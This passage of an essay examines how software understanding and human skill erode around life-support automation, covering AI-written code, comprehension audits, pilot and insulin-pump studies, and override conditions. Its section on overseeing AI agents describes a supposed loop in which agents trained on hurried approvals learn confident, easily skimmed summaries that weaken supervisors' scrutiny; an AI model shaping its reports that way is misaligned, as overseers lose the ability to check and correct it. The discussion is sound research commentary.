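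Naur's two anecdotes cannot prove that something is impossible, and he limited his conclusion to "certain kinds of large programs". Engineers do repair code whose authors are long gone, although the work is slow. His account is most useful for explaining why the loss of understanding goes unnoticed. A barn controller whose manufacturer has closed can run the fans for years, and the farmer has no reason to suspect a problem until it malfunctions. Starting again is also harder in a barn than in an office, because the animals need air while the new team learns.

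Bloomfield writes that organisations also lose expertise when a generation of engineers retires or when a company hands the work to contractors and suppliers. He adds that people are poor judges of how much they have lost, because of what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they understand a complicated thing until someone asks them to explain it step by step. An engineer who knows a controller's safety file from signing it off every year may discover only during a fault that they don't understand the controller itself.

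When a company loses most of its staff, its understanding of its products scatters, as the users of one medical implant found. The Argus II, made by the California company Second Sight, gave some sight back to people blinded by a disease of the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses sent pictures to a small computer worn by the patient, which passed signals to electrodes in the eye. Users saw patches of light and shade. More than 350 people had one of Second Sight's implants when the company ran short of money, and in 2020 it laid off most of its staff. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), an article by Strickland and Harris in IEEE Spectrum, tells the users' story. One of them, Ross Doerr, developed dizzy spells, and his doctors wanted an MRI scan. Because MRI uses a powerful magnet, they needed to know how the implant would behave during the scan. Doerr could not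 get an answer from the company and had a different kind of scan instead.

The Argus II restored some sight but did not keep anyone alive, so its users lost something precious when a part broke but had unlimited grace time in the sense used here. For a device that does sustain life, the case is a warning about the makers' side of the test. Doerr had doctors and a telephone, but the people who could have answered his question, though presumably still alive, no longer worked at the company whose number he had.

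### When AI writes the code

Naur assumed that whoever writes a program builds its theory along the way. Programmers now hand much of the writing to AI. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. These figures are self-reported, and all three companies sell AI that writes code. The figures also describe AI laboratories' software, not the program in a ventilator, and the share of lines AI writes is weak evidence of who made the important decisions.

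Still, some of the people involved describe the loss that Naur predicted. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who wrote that "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam says he barely looks at raw code any more. Software researchers have begun to call the result cognitive debt, meaning that the time saved in writing code must be spent later, when the code needs correcting and nobody understands it well enough.

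The most direct measurement comes from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). The researchers gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming tasks. Each person solved one by hand and one with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then hid errors in all three programs, such as a plus changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen.

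The drop from 88.5% to 80% weakly supports the worry. After adjustment for task order and participants' skill, people took 32.5 seconds to find each error in their own code and 41.6 seconds in the AI-assisted code, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Memory seems to explain part of the difference. Participants said they found 59.3% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code.

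Using AI cut programming time by about ten minutes, from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, while the search for errors afterwards took 30 seconds longer. For a program this small, written less than an hour or so earlier, cognitive debt does little harm. The 66.9% result matters more for maintenance, because maintainers mostly inherit code from strangers, and people understood a stranger's code considerably less well than code they had prompted an AI to write.

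Learning suffers more than this in studies of people who are new to the material. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used, and one group could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The paper reports that the AI group scored 17% lower, though the difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group also did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, which is the skill people need when a device fails. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic supported the work through its fellowship programme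 and published the finding, although it sells such assistants.

How much people learned seems to depend heavily on what they asked the AI for. The four participants who had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%. The groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the more curious ones may simply have learned more.

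In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 26 students wrote programs without AI and 29 with it. When asked about their own submissions immediately afterwards, the students without AI scored 0.53 out of 1 on average, and those with it scored 0.41. The gap was the same 48 hours later, which suggests that the AI users had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Of the AI users, 41% could not recall a single line of their own code, compared with 4% of the others.

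Newer tools do more of the programmer's work. A chatbot answers questions and leaves the user to assemble the program, while a coding agent writes and edits whole files by itself. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who used one or the other. When asked to identify their own code, chatbot users scored 0.96 and agent users about 0.59. On questions about the purpose of a piece of code, they scored 0.86 and 0.63. But on questions about changing the code, the two groups did equally well, at about 0.75 and 0.74. This result fits poorly with Naur's view that the ability to make good changes is the clearest sign that a programmer has the theory. The changes may have been simple enough for anyone who could read the code, even without a theory of it.

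In each experiment, people remembered less of the code that an AI wrote for them. But the programs took only minutes to write, and the longest delay before testing was two days. The people who diagnosed faults in Naur's example had spent years working with 200,000 lines of code. We can't infer from such short experiments how well the makers of an insulin pump would understand its program after five years of AI-written updates. The gap in understanding might widen as unexplained parts accumulate, or the makers might learn the system by testing and repairing it.

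### Using AI to understand old code

The same AI that writes code can read it, which might revive programs that Naur would have considered dead. An AI can explain an unfamiliar program at any hour, which would help with the reachability test. It can also write tests or help prove that the program meets its specification. CISA and its co-authors hope AI will help with this, and NASA recommends AI-assisted verification.

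The best evidence concerns finding and fixing flaws. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest, teams built automatic systems to search software that other people had written. In the final in August 2025, the systems worked through about 54 million lines of code. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, and they also found 18 real flaws. No team of people could have read that much code in that time. However, the systems were looking for security holes, which do not include errors such as a wrong temperature target in a barn controller.

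Formal proof goes further, but it has taken a lot of labor. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, matched its specification. The proof took some 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce that labor, and with less risk than one might expect. A simple checking program tests every step of a proof and rejects the wrong ones, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People still have to trust the specification, and someone who knows the barn or the patient has to judge whether it requires the right thing.

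Evidence that AI explanations improve people's own understanding is weaker. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found no difference in how well programmers answered questions about code with and without AI help. Most scored near the maximum, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit. People using AI also reacted 11.2% more slowly to a signal, a sign of greater mental effort, although they did not rate the work as harder. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 participants in which AI made no major difference to comprehension.

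*Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a more hopeful example. It followed student teams in a university course as they built software over several weeks. Students who used no AI understood their code well throughout, while the heaviest users understood very little of theirs midway through the project. Comprehension then improved, even in some teams that used as much AI as before. The report attributes this to instructors pointing out which students did not understand their code, after which those students tried to catch up the following week. There was no comparison group, so ordinary practice may account for some of the improvement, but heavy use of AI evidently did not prevent these teams from understanding their code once somebody checked.

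For life support, an AI that explains the code has to meet the same test as a human expert. An AI in a distant data centre would have been no help during the network failure that stopped the barn controller. A fluent explanation can also create the illusion of explanatory depth. A technician may feel that the fault is clear but be unable to say, a minute later, what would happen if the pump restarted. To test AI fairly against Naur's claim, researchers would need to give a new team an abandoned program, an AI and an urgent change to make, then compare the result with what the original programmers would have done. None of these experiments did that.

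### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, a systematic version of what the instructors on that course did informally. Independent auditors with long-term access to an AI company choose a piece of its work, such as a new component or a completed experiment. They study it before telling the team responsible, so that the team has no time to cram. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis defence, the team then explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.

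No individual has to know everything, but at least one member of the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. This allows the division of knowledge that Read and Hardwig described without leaving any part that nobody understands. Auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must hold back every release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything.

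The auditors do not need to examine everything either. If a fraction f of the company's projects would fail, and the auditors choose n projects at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same certainty takes 90 audits. Random audits therefore detect a general loss of understanding quickly but could easily miss the single neglected component that a patient's life depends on. A maker of life support would have to audit such components every time.

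The scheme is a proposal for AI laboratories, and nobody has reported a trial of it. Older industries have similar rules; regulators already examine the people who operate nuclear reactors, for example. One of the scheme's rules would need changing for medical devices or barns. Bodkin and colleagues consider two months a reasonable time for people who keep building on an important system to relearn it after an expert leaves. If an insulin pump fails during those two months, its user can be in danger within hours, so its maker would need a second person who understands each critical part before the first one leaves.

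## What supervising a reliable machine does to attention and skill

A person who understands a machine well can still fail to save the patient who depends on it, because they notice a fault too late or fumble a procedure they last practised years ago. The concern is that the machine's own reliability causes such lapses. If a ventilator or a barn controller hardly ever fails, the person in charge has little reason to watch it and no occasion to do its work. Bainbridge set out this reasoning step by step in 1983. She ran no experiment, but much of the later research tests some part of her account.

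### How a skilled operator becomes an unskilled one

Bainbridge had in mind an operator who used to run an industrial process by hand and now supervises the computer that runs it. The operator has to notice when the computer goes wrong and then take over.

Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments, in which people watch a display for a signal that rarely comes, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants make operators write readings in a log to hold their attention, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes in more variables than a person can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

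A closed loop can hide a developing fault. Suppose the air filter on a fish tank slowly clogs. The controller opens its valve wider to compensate, keeping the oxygen reading on target for three weeks while the valve goes from 40% to 100% open. The oxygen begins to fall only when the valve can open no further. Bainbridge called this camouflage. She recommended monitoring unusual control movements as well as final readings, so that the farmer would learn about the valve's unusual movement in the first week. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

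Operators who take over from the software need skills that fade without practice. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while inexperienced ones make it overshoot and swing around the target. After years of only monitoring, a former expert may be a beginner again, unable to tell whether the swings on the screen come from the fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

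The operator also starts without a current picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who has to act on an alarm at once doesn't have time for that. A takeover usually means something is wrong, so it also calls for more skill than ordinary running.

### Complacency, skill decay and the missing picture

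These problems affect different people and delay a rescue at different points, though researchers often discuss them together. A farmer whose barn controller has run well for two years may go from checking the barn every evening to checking it once a fortnight. This is automation complacency, which means checking a system less carefully because it has usually been right. He may still know how to open the vents by hand, but he will take longer to notice that he needs to.

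Complacency comes from trusting the machine, whereas the half-hour limit on attention applies just as much to someone who distrusts it. Complacency isn't always a mistake, since a farmer who inspected a reliable controller every hour would neglect the rest of the farm. The right amount of checking depends on how often the controller fails.

Skill decay can affect a farmer who watches closely. He sees the fans stop and goes straight to the barn, but he can't remember how to start the generator, so the delay comes when he tries to act. A neighbour who is both alert and skilled can still be slowed by a lack of information about the barn. If she answers a call at two in the morning, she may not know that two fans were already away for repair, or that the birds had been panting since the evening, so she takes longer to diagnose the problem.

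A louder alarm would help the complacent farmer but not the one who has forgotten how the generator works, who needs practice. Practice wouldn't help the neighbour find out what the fans had been doing that night, but a display of the past few hours could. So when people in an experiment perform badly after a breakdown, the result is little help in choosing a remedy until someone works out what those people had lost.

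### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

The broadest test is a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The effect is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when a machine does more of the work of collecting and analysing information, choosing an action and carrying it out. Within each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

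While the automation worked, more of it was associated with better performance, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. The difference after a breakdown looked largest between machines that only analysed information and machines that also chose the action. The average correlation for that comparison was −0.90, but it comes from only two experiments.

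Rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, so nobody can calculate from −0.34 how many more patients or flocks would die. In all but four of the experiments, the participants were students who were new to the task. They had no long-held skill to lose, so the effect probably comes from complacency and an incomplete picture of what the system is doing.

Experienced people may behave differently. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, gave expert operators realistic tasks in a simulator that reproduces a whole control room, and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental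 Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings in research on cars, including on whether partial automation changes a driver's mental workload at all. The trade-off is fairly well established for novices on simple tasks, but only a reasonable suspicion for a nurse or a grid engineer.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots are better subjects for research on skill decay because many have spent most of their careers supervising automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports simulator tests of 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours.

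The 16 pilots still flew well by hand, although only two of them ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. When they flew an arrival without either, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2% on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant, but 16 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate one.

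The pilots tested by Casner and colleagues remembered how to work their navigation equipment but did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the route automatically, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had trained on but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it. Later in the flight, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

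The pilots also diagnosed faults poorly. The researchers switched off the system that warns of instrument faults and then introduced some. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their altitude. Then the researchers made every airspeed reading false, the kind of fault that preceded the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. All but one pilot followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times.

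The study did not compare these pilots with their younger selves or with pilots who had flown without automation, so some of the weakness may have been there from the start. An older experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, provides some of the missing comparison. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

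Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when using the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This may mean that pilots who follow along with the computer keep their skills, or that distractible people are worse navigators.

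Manual skills can also decline with disuse. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots with contrasting amounts of practice and training fly an approach and landing using basic instruments. They found that practice and training made a significant difference.

If the same division holds in hospitals, it is mildly reassuring. Squeezing a hand-operated bag is more like hand-flying than navigation, so a nurse may keep that skill, which gains time, but lose more of the ability to work out what is wrong with the ventilator.

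### Doctors who worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Researchers could study its introduction because hospitals had records from before and after. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

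Researchers used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this fall. In an analysis that also accounted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist.

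But the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, after doctors started using AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the workload might explain the fall (comment to Science Media Centre UK, republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture.

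The researchers were surprised that detection fell most at the centres where it had started highest. That could mean the best doctors had the most skill to lose. Chance alone would also produce this pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good period tends to fall back towards its average afterwards.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, so that they searched less actively when the AI was off. Testing the same doctors again after a few weeks without AI would help separate the two explanations, since a habit of searching should return faster than a lost ability to recognise adenomas.

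### People whose insulin a machine controls

Insulin users most closely resemble the people the argument describes, because many used to do by hand what the machine now does and would have to do it again if the machine failed. The main task is carbohydrate counting, in which the user estimates the carbohydrate in a meal before eating and takes a matching dose of insulin, called a bolus.

Clinicians worried about losing this skill before automated systems were common. *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems* (Farrington, Murphy and Hovorka, 2020) reports interviews with 36 of them at five English clinics in 2017 and 2018. A doctor at a children's clinic feared that families would "deskill themselves" and not know what to do when something went wrong. Another said that users would still need to know how to manage low blood sugar and ketones, the acids that build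 up when insulin runs short. These were mostly predictions, and six of the 36 knew very little about the systems. But complacency can appear well before the skill is lost. A dietitian who had worked on trials had already seen participants become "a bit more lax" because they expected the system to correct their mistakes.

Users have since reported both problems. Nefs (2022), in *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, reviewed studies in which people forgot key tasks or became worse at counting carbohydrates. Some were very anxious about having to manage their diabetes themselves if the system broke down. Nefs does not say how common any of these experiences are.

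The most informative case is a trial in which people stopped managing their insulin doses completely and then had to start again. For eight weeks, 26 adults used a system that needed no carbohydrate counting or boluses, and their blood sugar improved. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* (Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 11 of them, who quickly came to trust the system. One woman checked by hand at first but stopped worrying after a day or two. One man carried his old pump for the first couple of weeks in case he could not trust the new one.

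At the end of the eight weeks, most of those interviewed struggled to go back, and several forgot their boluses. For almost all of them, the skills returned within a few days, though one man still sometimes forgot a bolus several months later. Another man, who had counted carbohydrates for about 17 years, found the first week or two odd but said the counting came back quickly. Most of them seem to have lost the habit of taking doses more than the ability to work out how large a dose should be.

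This evidence is encouraging but self-reported, and the interviews did not test how accurately anyone counted. Those interviewed had lived with diabetes for 20 years on average and had gone without the task for only eight weeks. They also went back to a working pump on a planned date. A user whose pump fails at night has to notice the failure, find an injection pen, choose a dose and check for ketones, and the trial did not put anyone in that position.

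### When a lost skill comes back

How well people first learned a skill seems to matter most. People who had lived with diabetes for twenty years kept their skills through eight weeks of automation. A child who starts on a fully automatic system at the age of three may reach adulthood without ever having counted the carbohydrates in a meal, and would then have no skill to recover. Bainbridge anticipated this problem in industry. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and they relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

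The time a failure allows also matters. A skill that takes three days to return is good enough if a manufacturer withdraws a pump with a month's notice. If the pump stops tonight and the user has several hours to act, they have to rely on whatever skill they still have.

Practice can preserve some abilities. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or using a simulator, which can be very primitive if it only has to teach how the process behaves. Diagnosis is harder to maintain. The pilots who had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments handled the faults no better than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suspect that airline training covers only a few familiar failures. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. There is therefore reasonable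 evidence that a little regular practice maintains hand skills, but only weak evidence that it maintains the ability to diagnose faults.

### Fewer failures against fewer rescues

Even if supervisors do get worse, automation may still save lives, because they have fewer failures to deal with. A simple model shows when it does:

unrecovered failures = failure rate × (1 − chance of human rescue)

Suppose the machines in a hospital fail 10 times a year and the staff rescue the patient 99% of the time. On average, the staff fail to rescue one patient a decade. The hospital then buys machines that fail only once a year, but the staff get out of practice.

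| Machines | Failures a year | Chance of rescue | Unrecovered failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 99% | 0.1 |
| New, staff slightly out of practice | 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| New, break-even | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| New, staff badly out of practice | 1 | 80% | 0.2 |

The new machines halve the losses if the rescue rate falls to 95% and double them if it falls to 80%. Because they fail a tenth as often, they reduce losses as long as the share of failed rescues grows less than tenfold. That share was 1% with the old machines, so the hospital is worse off only if it rises above 10%.

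If staff had rescued only half the patients, five a year would have died when the old machines failed. With the new machines, at most one a year could die, even if staff rescued nobody. Lost skill can cancel the benefit of a more reliable machine only where people were very good at rescue before. Nurses with a hand-operated bag may have been that good, but such success is much less likely where a patient must be rescued within seconds.

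The chance of rescue can also fall without any loss of skill. Suppose nine of the ten yearly failures were easy and staff always rescued the patient, while the tenth was hard and they failed one time in ten, for an overall rescue rate of 99%. If the new machine removes the nine easy failures, the rate drops to 90%, though the staff are as good as before and just as many patients die. Bainbridge made the related point that automation takes away the easy parts of the job. A hospital whose rescue rate dropped would have to compare similar failures before blaming the staff.

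None of the studies above gives the chance of rescue before and after automation for any life-support machine. But Casner's results show how much that chance can depend on the fault. The same 16 pilots diagnosed the false airspeed 94% of the time, the lagging altimeter 81% and the skewed heading indicator 56%.

The model also treats people as a backup that matters only after a failure. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, criticise this view throughout their field. They argue that human factors treats variability in human performance as a defect to be removed by training, procedures or automation, although systems work largely because people adapt to conditions the designers did not foresee. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams had new equipment to monitor patients on heart-lung bypass. Before each operation, the teams carried out their own elaborate set-up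 because they could not otherwise follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

A failure count would not have recorded this work, because its purpose was to prevent failures. A hospital that measures one failure a year with such a team should not expect the same rate after replacing the team with people who only respond to alarms. However, Hollnagel and Dekker argue from cases and do not measure how often adaptation helps or harms. An anaesthetist who is free to rearrange a display can also rearrange it wrongly. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variability has to stay within limits, but they don't say how to set them.

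### People who oversee AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out many steps towards a goal by itself, as Claude did in Sol's tent. In *The Comprehension Gap* and similar experiments, people remembered less of the code AI had written for them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim more broadly that when people supervise agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge and other researchers' studies, and report no experiment of their own.

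Some of the cited evidence comes from measurements. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, and they mistake fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In one early experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Other evidence comes from developers who describe boredom and difficulty paying attention.

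The slogan is an inference from these findings. The developers' shortcuts show that people oversee agents badly, but they may have done so from the first day. Writing an essay with AI is not oversight. To show that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them, researchers would have to test the same supervisors at the start and again months later, and Mitchell and colleagues present no such test.

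They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired supervisors approve plans quickly, and if a company trains its agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make the next supervisor even less careful. Each step is plausible, but they have not observed the whole loop.

Mitchell and colleagues do not expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that users have to authorise an agent's actions rather than judge search results, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a fair reason to doubt the comparison, though it is a prediction, as is the view that people will adapt.

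They propose planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the supervisor catches, which could supply the missing evidence. If the same people caught fewer errors of similar difficulty each month, that would support the claim, while a steady rate would count against it. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so the planted errors would have to be rare. For an insulin pump or a ventilator, the test would also have to run in a simulator, because a patient would receive the wrong treatment if the supervisor missed an error.

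## What a person needs in order to take over, and what the rules demand

An alert and well-practised supervisor can still lose the patient if the only manual control is a menu on a frozen screen. A person can override the software and keep the living thing alive only if five conditions hold:

1. The person notices that something is wrong.
2. They understand enough to choose an action that helps, even if they don't know the cause.
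3. They have the authority to act, and a manual path that does not run through the failed software.
4. They have the skill to carry the action out.
5. They have time to do all of this before serious harm.

Suppose a software fault closes the oxygen valve on a fish farm, and the fish will suffocate in 20 minutes. The night worker hears an alarm, confirms the shortage with a handheld meter, opens a hand valve on a spare cylinder and restores the oxygen within eight minutes.

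If any one of these conditions is missing, the fish die. If the alarm depends on the faulty controller, it may stay silent while she sorts feed in the next building. If she mistakes the gasping for disease, she may spend the 20 minutes treating the water. If the spare cylinder opens only from the controller's touchscreen, or the manager has taken home the key to the valve cabinet, she cannot use it. If nobody has ever shown her the hand valve, she may still be struggling with it when the time runs out. If she is on call at home, 25 minutes away, she will arrive too late even if every other condition is met.

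Small gaps in each condition also add up. If each of the five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice the conditions tend to fail together, on holidays and at night, so the true figure is higher, but it can't exceed the figure for the weakest condition. Suppose the manual path works only 30% of the time because the cabinet is usually locked, and the other four conditions each hold 95% of the time. If the conditions are independent, the override works about 24% of the time. Perfect training would raise that to 26%, while leaving the key on a hook, so that the path works 90% of the time, would raise it to 73%.

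Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a similar list for AI systems. Information about a problem must be available, the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible. They group authority and skill together as the ability to act, and treat time as an influence on several conditions. For life support it makes sense to list authority, skill and time separately, because a locked cabinet and an untrained worker need different remedies, and people who have everything else can still fail for lack of time. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They tested whether their framework helped people plan oversight in four cases, including insulin delivery, but did not measure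 whether it prevented harm.

### Insulin users who have to work around the pump

In principle, the user of an automated insulin system has plenty of control. Gaube and colleagues give her final authority in their insulin case. She can refuse a suggested dose, give her own, change the target or switch the automation off. She also has information from outside the system, since she can feel the shaking and sweating of low blood sugar and test blood from her finger.

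Users report less freedom than this. For *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*, Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen (2026) interviewed five adults in Norway who exercised regularly and wore Medtronic's MiniMed 780G pump. This hybrid system adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself but relies on the user to announce meals and exercise. Users have to set a higher blood sugar target one to two hours before exercise, so that less insulin is active in the body when they start. One participant pointed out that people on a visit don't plan an hour ahead to cycle home but leave when it suits them.

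The automatic mode also worked poorly when people's routines changed. One participant had moved from an inactive job to a physical one, and the pump, still adapted to the old job, gave too much insulin. The participant's blood sugar fell too low at least three or four times a day. When users with this problem asked the health service for help, it told them to turn automatic mode off until the pump had adapted. People who trained hard had trouble on rest days and sick days. Sometimes the pump stopped the background insulin because of a low reading and then would not deliver the dose a user wanted for the next meal. One participant wanted to be able to override the pump, and would have signed a document accepting responsibility for the result.

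Five volunteers are too few to show how common these problems are, and all five had university degrees and fairly well-controlled diabetes. No one checked whether the doses they wanted would have been right. But the interviews show a weakness in the authority that Gaube and colleagues describe. A user who disagreed with the program about one dose often had to give up all of its help, including its protection against low blood sugar. Manual mode also bypasses only the program that chooses the dose. The insulin still comes from the same pump through the same tube, so if the pump breaks, the user has to inject insulin with a pen.

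Some users stay in automatic mode but misreport what they eat. Nefs describes people who enter carbohydrates they don't intend to eat, which is called a phantom bolus. If a user's settings call for one unit of insulin per 10 grams, a false 30-gram snack produces three extra units. Hjortdahl and colleagues explain that others eat before exercise without entering the food, so that the pump won't give a mealtime dose. The pump then calculates from false information, and it may give more insulin anyway when its sensor detects the rise in blood sugar.

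Phantom boluses are a sign that users lack authority, since they control the dose by hand through the only input the system accepts, entering meals they haven't eaten. That doesn't mean users know best. Nefs writes that these systems need people to stop micromanaging and let the program correct some highs and lows at its own pace. She also suspects that phantom boluses are more common than clinicians realise, because patients hesitate to admit to them. A clinician who adjusts the settings from a record full of invented meals may make the dosing worse.

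Designers can give users an option between accepting the software's decisions and switching it off. The system that Lakshman and colleagues studied had "Boost" and "Ease Off" buttons, which temporarily raised or lowered insulin delivery while the automation kept running. Users could also set the blood sugar target anywhere from 4.4 to 11.0 mmol/l. A user who has caught a cold or is about to climb a hill can adjust for this without reporting food she hasn't eaten. The buttons work through the software, so they help when it has wrong or missing information but not when it has crashed.

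### Systems whose users can change the program

Some people with diabetes have written their own control software. The code and building instructions for open-source systems such as OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop are public, so anyone can read how the program chooses a dose and change it. In *Why #WeAreNotWaiting*, Braune, Gajewska and colleagues (2021) explain that each user builds their own system and uses it at their own risk. Users can set a glucose target that a commercial pump would not allow. One person in their survey complained that manufacturers fixed an unambitious target because they worried more about legal liability than about what patients wanted.

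Braune and colleagues surveyed 722 adults with diabetes and 175 people caring for children with it, in 35 countries. The group was unusual in that more than 80% had a university education and about a quarter worked in information technology. Their motives were more ordinary, since 81% of the adults who answered the question wanted to put their diabetes on "auto-pilot" and deal with the technology less often. Most seem to have wanted control over the program so they could then leave it alone. Someone who builds a system and then ignores it for three years may be as out of practice as any other user, but she still knows where to find the code and the people who understand it.

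Burnside, Lewis and colleagues ran the main randomised trial, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). It included 48 children and 49 adults (Medical Xpress, *Automated insulin delivery ups time in target glucose range*, 2022). Of these, 44 used an open-source system and 53 used a pump with a glucose sensor but without automated delivery. Over 24 weeks, the share of time that blood sugar stayed between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/l rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the comparison group (ACP, *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target*, 2023). The difference between these changes is 13.2 percentage points, or a little over three hours a day. According to AJMC, a journal on managed care, nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis,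 a dangerous build-up of acids caused by a lack of insulin.

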